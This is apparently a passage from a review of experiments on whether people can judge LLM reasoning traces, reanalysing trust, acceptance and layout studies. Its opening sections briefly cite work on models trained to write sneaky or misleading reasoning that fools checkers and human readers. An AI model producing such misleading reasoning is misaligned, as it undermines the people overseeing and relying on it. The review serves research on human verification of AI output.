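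The best evidence for the argument comes from tests on AI models. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky models to attack checking models of different sizes. After the first round, no attack beat a checker a hundredth of the writer's size within the training limit. Some attacks still beat a checker a thousandth of the writer's size until round four.

Readers don't always need to be able to solve a problem to notice misleading reasoning about it. Some of Danry and colleagues' misleading explanations were logically invalid, so they wouldn't have supported the verdict even if every statement in them had been true. For false headlines, these explanations were about 0.23 points less persuasive than the valid ones. A reader can notice that a reason is irrelevant without knowing anything about the topic. False premises are harder to notice, because the text may contain nothing that looks wrong.

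Ability seems to set an upper limit on how well people judge reasoning, with time and clear writing determining how close they get to it. Most adults can do school maths, but Kirchner and colleagues' raters had 45 seconds and no calculator or scratch paper. When the team trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and raters judged them less accurately even though the problems were no harder. Wen and colleagues' reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, but raters had three minutes.

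### Equal trust is not the same as being unable to tell

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecepChain*, report that people trusted misleading maths reasoning traces nearly as much as benign ones. Yu (2025), in *User Deception Using Chain of Thought Attack Methods on Large Language Models*, found that 12 participants trusted clean and misleading answers to a similar degree, but got fewer questions right when the answers were misleading.

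Misleading and honest reasoning can receive the same average trust rating even when many readers can tell them apart. Suppose 100 readers all rate an honest trace 5 out of 7 for trust. Shown a misleading one, 20 of them find the flaw and rate it 2, while the other 80 find it unusually convincing and rate it 5.75 on average. The overall average is still 5. This is a realistic concern with text trained to convince, since it may gain trust from the people it fools while losing it among those who notice the flaw.

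Trust also depends on many things besides whether a reader has found something wrong, such as the tone of the text and the reader's opinion of AI. In Park and colleagues' study, deleting a reasoning step lowered average trust only slightly but more than doubled the share of readers who reported an error. Trust ratings alone would not have shown most of that effect.

Equal trust in misleading and benign traces can partly reflect good checking. If many of the benign traces contain the model's own mistakes, careful readers will mark those down too, and the two average ratings will move closer together. A rater who gives nearly everything a 5 might also still pick out the misleading trace when shown it beside an honest one and asked to choose. With few raters, a study can also miss a real difference.

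If people trust misleading traces less, they may have recognised an attempt to mislead, found an ordinary error, or disliked clumsy writing. Trust ratings are therefore better evidence of how willing people are to rely on a trace than of whether they can tell misleading traces from honest ones. To test that ability, researchers have to ask people to sort the traces, and count the honest ones they reject as well as the misleading ones they catch.

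## Whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge the answer

Most people who open a reasoning trace want to know whether to believe the answer. They can judge this correctly without finding the faulty step or suspecting manipulation. The simplest way to test whether traces help is to show some people only the answer and others the same answer with its reasoning, then ask both groups whether the answer is right.

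Seeing the reasoning can persuade people, which makes them accept more answers whether right or wrong, or inform them, which helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In signal detection terms, if accepting a right answer counts as a hit, persuasion makes the criterion (c) more negative and information raises sensitivity (d′).

### One answer, five presentations

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't ignore it and work out the answer themselves. They hired high-school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a notoriously hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which shows its raw reasoning trace. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents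 for every correct judgment. The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes, so the traces had not been manipulated to mislead readers.

Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by a different model. The other two groups saw explanations that DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards from the problem and the answer alone. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was correct. The other saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

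In one problem, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. Its trace contains the working and several checks of whether a shortcut is valid. The one-sided argument is a tidy derivation. In the two-sided explanation, the case against the answer is mostly a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader could use that list to check the answer or take it as a sign that the answer is doubtful.

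### Traces and right answers

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The acceptance rates are from Palod and colleagues, and the last two columns are derived from those rates. In their abstract, they call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and say that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

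For traces, however, these figures suggest that seeing the reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too, from 54% to about 70%. Sensitivity was also as high with traces as with two-sided explanations.

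The paper is right that traces made people more accepting. The criterion moved from −0.18 to −0.39, which on its own would have led people to accept more wrong answers, but they also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and this cancelled out the effect. The trace group differed from the two-sided group almost entirely in its willingness to accept answers. If the trace group had kept its own sensitivity but been as strict as the two-sided group, it would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, nearly the same as the two-sided group.

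The two-sided and summary groups both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided group as the only one that did both. The summary group's margins were smaller. The one-sided argument best fits their other description, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The group that saw it still had higher sensitivity than the group that saw no explanation.

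Their preference for two-sided explanations makes more sense if accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one, because that group accepted the fewest wrong answers. To reflect such costs, they report a score called F₀.₅. It combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that people accept), and gives precision more weight:

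F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The published scores are 0.606 for two-sided explanations and 0.589 for traces. The 0.589 looks like a mistake, because the trace group's published precision of 57.9% and recall of 76.0% give 0.608. The two groups were about equal on this measure too.

### How much of this could be chance

These results don't prove that traces help, because each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments. The trace group's 75.0% acceptance rate, for example, has a 95% interval of 65.7% to 82.5%. By a rough calculation, acceptance of right answers rose by between 2 and 28 points. For wrong answers, the trace could have raised or lowered acceptance by up to 14 points. Sensitivity was 0.42 higher than in the answer-only group, but the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so there may have been no gain.

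Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each person's eight judgments as independent. The choice of problems also adds uncertainty. Every participant saw the same four problems plus four random ones, so half of the wrong-answer judgments in each group are about just two problems.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix all use the two-sided group as the point of comparison. None compares traces with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support a claim about traces. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the trace and two-sided groups (odds ratio 1.01, p = .933).

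Two-sided explanations did better in two tests of people's judgments. Compared with people who read them, the answer-only group had lower odds of judging correctly (odds ratio 0.72, p = .032), and readers of the one-sided argument had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (1.73, p = .017). With a dozen such tests, one result below .05 wouldn't be surprising even if the groups didn't differ. The first result also depends on the method, since the same appendix gives the plain difference in accuracy as 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). Two-sided explanations may well be better than no explanation, but 25 people per group is too few to be sure.

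### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

They write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their figures, every kind of explanation went with less false trust than the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote, and suggest that the answer-only group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave some help to the participants who saw them.

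False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it can fall when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the trace group would accept 75 right and 54 wrong, a false trust rate of 41.9%. The answer-only group would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, a rate of about 47%.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would have been about 7% with the trace and 9% with the answer alone. The 42% false trust figure is therefore very misleading as a measure of reasoning traces alone, because it also reflects R1's accuracy.

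### Readers who couldn't solve the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
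| Trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who didn't know the solution and saw only the answer did no better than chance at judging it. Those who saw a trace judged about 60% of answers correctly. Palod and colleagues say that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident of solving the problem. That holds for the middle column, but among people who couldn't solve the problem, the trace group had the highest accuracy and the least false trust.

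The left-hand column has too few judgments to interpret. The published percentages are consistent with only 11 judgments for traces (7 of 11 is 63.6%) and 13 for two-sided explanations (8 of 13 is 61.5%).

If people can judge reasoning only as well as they can solve the problem, every figure in the right-hand column should be 50%. The trace group's 58.9% suggests that they may do slightly better, perhaps because traces for wrong answers contain more digressions or hesitation, but there are too few judgments to be confident.

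### When readers found the trace helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of traces, the lowest rate for any kind of explanation, and for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, the highest. V3 had written those arguments without any information about how R1 reached its answer, so people seem to have been rating how clear the text was.

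The paper's percentages for the trace group can be turned back into counts:

| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Readers who found a trace helpful accepted almost all the answers, including 84% of the wrong ones. This is the study's best evidence for the authors' worry that a satisfying trace makes readers less critical. Readers who found the trace unhelpful were stricter and also seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the numbers are small.

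It isn't clear whether people's opinion of the trace affected their judgment of the answer or the other way around. They were asked whether the trace was helpful after they had judged the answer, so anyone who had decided the answer was wrong had a reason to call the trace unhelpful. A trace could also seem unhelpful because the reader had spotted a mistake in it.

### Solving problems alongside an AI

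*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that is closer to everyday use. The researchers gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admissions test, with an AI chat beside each one. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask it anything, but they chose the final answer themselves. The researchers selected the problems so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which means anyone who always copied it would score 5 out of 10.

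| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, but the traces may not be the cause, because that group also used a different model. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its raw trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used it for the answer-only and summary groups and gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. The two models had solved the same number of problems when tested beforehand, but they could still differ in how clearly they wrote, how convincing their mistakes sounded and how well they handled follow-up questions.

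The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's final answer, and could move on without pressing it. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so traces may be more harmful than they appear. But the button might equally have made people do worse, because some may have skipped it and tried to guess the model's answer from a long trace that weighed up several options.

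The scores don't show what went wrong, either. A score of 5.46 could mean that people nearly always followed the AI, even when it was wrong, or that they talked themselves out of some of its right answers. Fernandes and colleagues favour the first reading and write that this group performed at the level of the AI alone, although their own test found that the group's score was significantly above 5. In written comments, 35% of the full-trace group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group.

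The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing anything. The two groups solved almost the same number of problems (p = .639), but the summary group trusted the AI more. This comparison also matters most to users of the leading commercial models, who never see more than a summary.

### Overestimating one's own performance

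All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems when they had solved about six. Their estimates barely correlated with their scores (0.07 to 0.10), even though the researchers promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate was exactly right.

The full-trace group overestimated its score by the most. Its average estimate was within 0.01 of the answer-only group's, but its actual score was 0.72 lower, which accounts for the whole difference in overestimation.

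Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken a pleasant experience for a successful one. Both kinds of trace made the AI more interesting to use, and people who enjoyed it more also overestimated their performance more. But the data can't establish the direction, since believing they were doing well may have made people enjoy using the AI more.

Some of the overestimation also comes from the choice of problems. Fernandes and colleagues deliberately kept problems that the AI often got wrong, and didn't tell participants. Someone used to chatbots that handle such problems well could reasonably have guessed eight out of ten. That guess would be wrong, but it wouldn't show poor insight into their own thinking.

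A better measure compares each person's confidence in their right and wrong answers. People were only slightly more confident when they were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 59% of the time in the answer-only and summary groups, and 56% in the full-trace group. Chance would be 50%. The differences between groups were within noise, so seeing the reasoning didn't help people work out which of their answers to doubt.

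### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The most informative comparison for ordinary factual questions is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an AI they called Theta, which was right half the time. The response could include an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations were justifications of a given answer, not reasoning traces.

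| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values follow from the published percentages. The negative values reflect the choice of questions rather than carelessness. Kim and colleagues used questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

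Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. This is closer to pure persuasion than the result Palod and colleagues found for traces.

Sources had a different effect from explanations, raising agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and cutting agreement with wrong ones by 10. A source lets the reader check the answer against something else, while an explanation is more text from the system whose answer is in doubt. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of that drop.

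Participants clicked on a source link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have clicked more, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant pages, which AI systems don't always provide.

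Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. That fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers notice contradictions more than missing steps.

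Kim and colleagues also say that contradictory explanations led to less reliance on wrong answers than no explanation. Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers 73.2% of the time, averaged over responses with and without sources, which is only 3.5 points more than with a contradictory explanation. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions could easily explain the difference.

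### An explanation in place of the evidence

The risk grows when an explanation replaces the material a reader would otherwise check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people verify details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation of the detail.

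Overall accuracy was similar, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%. Acceptance was not: the three groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the details. Combining these figures shows how often each group accepted a wrong one. If f is that rate and 30% of the details are wrong, then

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × (2f − 1)

so f was about 26% with the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The explanation group also accepted nearly all the right details, about 98%. Sensitivity comes out between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups. The explanations hardly changed how well people could tell right from wrong, but they made people much readier to accept.

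However, Irons and colleagues gave participants good reason to trust the explanations. They told the explanation group that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. In fact they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. A favourable explanation therefore looked like an independent checker's approval. The 60% figure shows the risk of presenting advocacy as verification, and it probably overstates the effect of an explanation when people know the AI is defending its own answer.

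### What the experiments agree on

When an AI's answers came with reasoning or an explanation, participants accepted more of them in two experiments and reported more trust in a third. None of the three studies shows that reasoning alone made people better at rejecting wrong answers. With a trace or explanation, participants accepted wrong answers about as often as without one in Palod and colleagues' study, and slightly more often in Kim and colleagues'. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people's scores stayed level or fell.

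The results differ for correct answers. Reasoning helped people accept them in the studies by Palod and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, but didn't raise scores in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. This may be because of how well participants could do unaided. Palod and colleagues' readers were guessing without the trace, so almost any information could help. Fernandes and colleagues' participants already outscored the AI, so they had less to gain. The same may be true of the students in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), who judged maths answers with 83.6% accuracy from the answer alone and 80.9% with a justification.

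Longer reasoning doesn't seem to persuade people more than brief reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted hiring decisions, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Agreement with the AI was 88.7% without its reasoning, 90.0% with a brief version and 90.7% with a long one. Participants then received a personality score for each candidate and learned that the AI didn't have it. Agreement fell to 77.3% among those who saw no reasoning, but fell less among those who saw it, to 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one.

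The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points when people saw no reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads people to make less use of information they have and the AI lacks. But they also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy before people saw the personality score, which left those groups less room to improve and may explain part of the difference. The agreement figures are better evidence for their conclusion, because people who knew that the AI lacked important information still deferred to it more when they could read its reasoning.

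Layout could matter as well as length, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares several ways of presenting the same kind of reasoning.

### How often the AI is right

Palod, Fernandes, Kim and their colleagues all set the AI's accuracy at 50%. This gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, but it also makes people who readily accept the AI's answers look worse at judging them than they would with a reliable system.

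If the AI were right 90% of the time and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the trace group would judge 72% of answers correctly, the two-sided group 66% and the answer-only group 59%. Traces and two-sided explanations tied in the experiment, but traces would lead here only because trace readers accept answers more often. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, two-sided explanations would lead by 56% to 52%.

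Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% system without reading anything would do better than all of these groups. About five in six of the answers that the trace group rejected would have been right. Real users would presumably accept many more right answers, but also more wrong ones, once they learned how reliable the system was. To reject the wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, readers would need a sensitivity well above the 0.57 that traces gave them here.

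## How the layout of a trace changes what people catch

A better layout might make readers somewhat better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The same reasoning can appear as a block of text, a plan followed by working, or a diagram of boxes and arrows, and some of these should make errors easier to find. In September 2026, Lim, Shin and Hong compared six layouts in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They conclude that people prefer elaborate layouts but check plain step-by-step text better, though their counts support only part of this conclusion.

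### Six layouts of one problem

The researchers used 27 problems: primary-school arithmetic, factual questions with background passages, and logic puzzles. GPT-5 answered each one under six prompts, which asked for:

- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several separate attempts
- a plan followed by its solution
- a series of sub-questions
- a general template filled in for the problem

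The team kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six layouts, then planted one error each in some of the traces for nine of those problems.

Fifty students took part. In the error-spotting task, each student saw one problem in all six layouts, with sound reasoning in some and flawed reasoning in others. They named the faulty step or chose "no error" or "I cannot determine". The counts below come from the paper's appendix, and the d′ values are calculated from them.

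| Layout | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | d′ | Named the right step | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 2.9 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 2.8 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 2.7 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 2.6 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 2.2 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
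| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 2.7 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

Lim and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 7.7% (2 of 26) for plain text and 19.2% (5 of 26) for plan-then-solve, a difference of three judgments. If the two layouts had the same underlying false-alarm rate, a difference at least this large would still occur about 40% of the time (p = .42 by Fisher's exact test). They also count "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, so some of these false alarms may come from students who were unsure.

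Students also caught slightly more of the flawed plan-then-solve traces, so their sensitivity was nearly the same for both layouts. Any difference between the layouts here is mostly in how readily people object, which may also explain the effect of confident wording.

The oddest result, in the top row, is that students who saw an answer without requested reasoning separated flawed from sound versions as well as anyone, so they can't have been relying much on the layout. They saw the same problem six times, and every sound version gave the same answer. Almost everyone who named a faulty step in a flawed trace also said the error changed the final answer, so a student who had already read a sound version could probably spot a flawed one from its last line. Park and colleagues' readers, who missed far more errors, saw only one trace each.

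### Finding the faulty step

The gap is much larger for locating the flawed step. Among students who named a step in a flawed trace, 95.5% picked the right one in plain text and 57.1% in plan-then-solve. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p is about .004, treating the judgments as independent).

This result still rests on only six flawed traces per layout, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in just three arithmetic problems and three logic problems for these two layouts. Two or three awkwardly placed errors could account for all nine wrong steps that students named in plan-then-solve.

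The errors planted in the plan-then-solve traces may have been ambiguous. Students who named a step then said what kind of error it was. Of the 12 who found the right step in plan-then-solve, none chose the type that the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. The location of an error can also be unclear, because a plan can state a fact that the working then repeats. If a plan for the triangle problem lists the sides as 5 and 13, and a later step calculates √(25 + 169), a reader could fairly point to either line, but only one would count as correct.

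Simplicity doesn't explain the results either. With sub-questions, an elaborate layout, students found the right step 19 times out of 21. The direct answer, the simplest layout, scored 15 out of 25, but that figure means little because a layout without steps gives students nothing definite to point to. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits this layout poorly.

They also acknowledge that the six prompts produced text that differed in wording, length and detail. A student who struggled with a plan-then-solve trace may have struggled because of what GPT-5 wrote in it rather than how it was laid out, and the experiment can't separate the two.

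### Did people prefer the wrong layout?

Plan-then-solve won the vote for most helpful layout by 13 to 11. One student switching to plain text would have made it a tie.

Students' opinions matched their performance fairly well when the questions were about errors. Thirteen students said sub-questions made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, and 10 said plain text did. These were the two layouts in which students located errors best. Only five chose plan-then-solve. For detecting incorrect steps, 16 students chose plain text and 9 chose the runner-up.

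Plan-then-solve did best on other questions. Sixteen students said it made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and four said the same of plain text. This is better evidence for the concern, raised in the paper, that a layout can reassure people without helping them check. The paper also describes the risk of high trust combined with low willingness to verify, but willingness to verify hardly differed between the layouts. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), plan-then-solve averaged 2.64 and plain text 2.44.

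### Interactive steps, code and graphs

Structure did seem to help when Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of four formats in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025). They analysed results from 125 of the students. Each student checked ten solutions to primary-school maths problems, said whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't. Nine of the ten solutions had a planted error, each of a different type.

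One group read the reasoning as plain text. Another stepped through the same reasoning with the important quantities in colour. A third saw it as simplified computer code, and a fourth as a graph with arrows connecting the given numbers to each intermediate result.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
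| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The graph did best on every measure, but the evidence favours the interactive formats as a group. Readers were significantly more accurate with all three than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at finding steps, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another in accuracy at judging solutions. No two formats differed significantly in time taken. The paper also reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = .004) for judging solutions, finding steps and time taken. Three different measures would almost never produce the same figure, so at least some of these are probably copying errors.

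A bigger problem with the accuracy scores is that someone who called every solution incorrect without reading it would score 90%, beating all four groups. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study barely tests false alarms, and an interactive format could raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues say that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions and tired people out.

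The localisation scores are more convincing, because suspicion alone is unlikely to have raised them from 66% to 85%. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a suspicious student who guessed would usually name the wrong step.

### Why structure might help in one study and not the other

Zhou and colleagues made all four formats from the same solution, so the interactive versions rearranged its reasoning. The plan-then-solve prompt added a plan to the working, so students had more to read and check.

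The interactive formats also kept the problem visible beside the reasoning, with a short list of its quantities below, and showed each quantity in the same colour throughout. Two of the formats showed the steps one at a time. For the triangle problem, a student would see "legs: 5 cm and 12 cm" while reading each step, and a step that used 13² instead of 12² would not match the list. With a plain trace, the reader has to remember the numbers or scroll back.

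Plain-text readers in this study also had more room to improve. They found about two-thirds of the faulty steps, while those in the study by Lim and colleagues named the right step 21 times out of 22.

Participants got all of the aids together, so nobody knows which one helped. If it was the list of quantities, adding that list to ordinary text might help nearly as much as drawing a graph.

### Colours that made people less careful

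One of these aids, highlighting, looks risky on its own. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models highlight important facts in a question and use the same colours where those facts appeared in the reasoning. They then asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

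Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. Students accepted more of the right answers with highlights (84.5%, up from 78.8%), but they also accepted more of the wrong ones (45.2%, up from 27.8%). If an accepted right answer counts as a hit, their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Their criterion moved from −0.11 to −0.45, which means they were more inclined to accept any answer. With roughly 30 people per group, the increase in accepted wrong answers is unlikely to be chance, but the increase in accepted right answers easily could be.

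Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, this is true only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, readers would accept more wrong answers than they would without highlights.

A highlight shows where a number came from, but not whether the model used it properly. The mistaken triangle trace gives half of 5 × 12 as the perimeter. Both numbers come from the question, so highlighting them would make the step look well supported even though the formula is wrong.

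Zhou and colleagues borrowed the idea of colour from this work, yet their students caught more errors. The task may explain the difference. Zhou's students had to name the faulty step and had no time limit, which gave them a reason to read every line. The students in the highlighting study only had to say "correct" or "incorrect", and they sped up by a quarter. Colours may help people who are already checking but lead others to skim. Testing this would require using both tasks in the same experiment.

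### What defeats readers of long traces

Traces averaged about four steps in the layout study and had at most seven in the interactive one, but real traces can exceed a hundred. *When the Chain Breaks* asked nine experienced users, mostly AI researchers and developers, to understand a faulty trace, find its errors and explain them.

Besides length and repetition, the main difficulty was backtracking and branching, which left four of the nine people unable to connect conclusions to the statements they depended on. One complained of abrupt jumps, and another said the model seemed to forget the logic it had used earlier. Some started with the plan, some started with the main assumptions, and some searched the repetitive parts for signs of trouble. Several fell back on web searches or their own knowledge. These survey answers from nine people suggest what goes wrong, but they don't measure how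 many errors each difficulty causes people to miss.

Better layouts can make long traces easier to understand. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 people on raw DeepSeek-R1 traces and two interactive displays that grouped the steps into phases and summarized each phase. With either display, participants understood the traces better and reported less effort. But a reader can understand a model's strategy and still miss a false step. Another AI model also wrote the summaries, so someone who read only those would learn of a problem only if that model had included it.

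Felder and colleagues also tried a graph but dropped it after a trial with four experts. In dense traces, crossing lines and the effort of searching the diagram cancelled out any advantage over reading in order. A graph may therefore not help with traces of a hundred steps, even though one did well with four to seven.

### A tool that marks the errors

*When the Chain Breaks* introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that does some of the checking. It splits a trace into sentences and uses an AI model to identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims by searching the web, and checks logical steps with a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Then it marks suspected errors in red and draws their effects on later steps.

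The researchers tested it on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences.

| Method | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% | 0.470 |

ReasonDiag found more errors than the simple prompt, but about seven in ten of its flags were false, and its combined score was lower. Of the false flags, 44% came from the tool's earlier mistakes spreading to later sentences. In one trace, the tool wrongly rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had found a web page about a related but different claim. It then flagged a run of 18 sentences that depended on that statement.

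The researchers prefer this balance because users must search the whole trace to find a missed error but can check a false flag quickly. That is reasonable if users can tell false flags from true ones, but doing so requires checking whether a step follows, which they already found hard. Users may also learn to ignore a tool that is usually wrong.

Sixteen other people tried the tool on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating erroneous steps. One of them, a maths student, followed a wrong answer in a 97-step trace back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. That error would be tedious to find in plain text. The paper also claims that the tool works better than reading plain text alone, but no group in the study read only plain text. The ratings can't show how many errors people would have found without the tool,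 or how many of its false flags they believed. Some users also complained that the connecting lines became impossible to follow, much as the experts had said of the graph that Felder and colleagues abandoned.

### Traces that train models well

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training models to write traces that people find easy to read, but this may reduce accuracy. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. They used four kinds of training text: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote from them, and short correct derivations generated by an algorithm.

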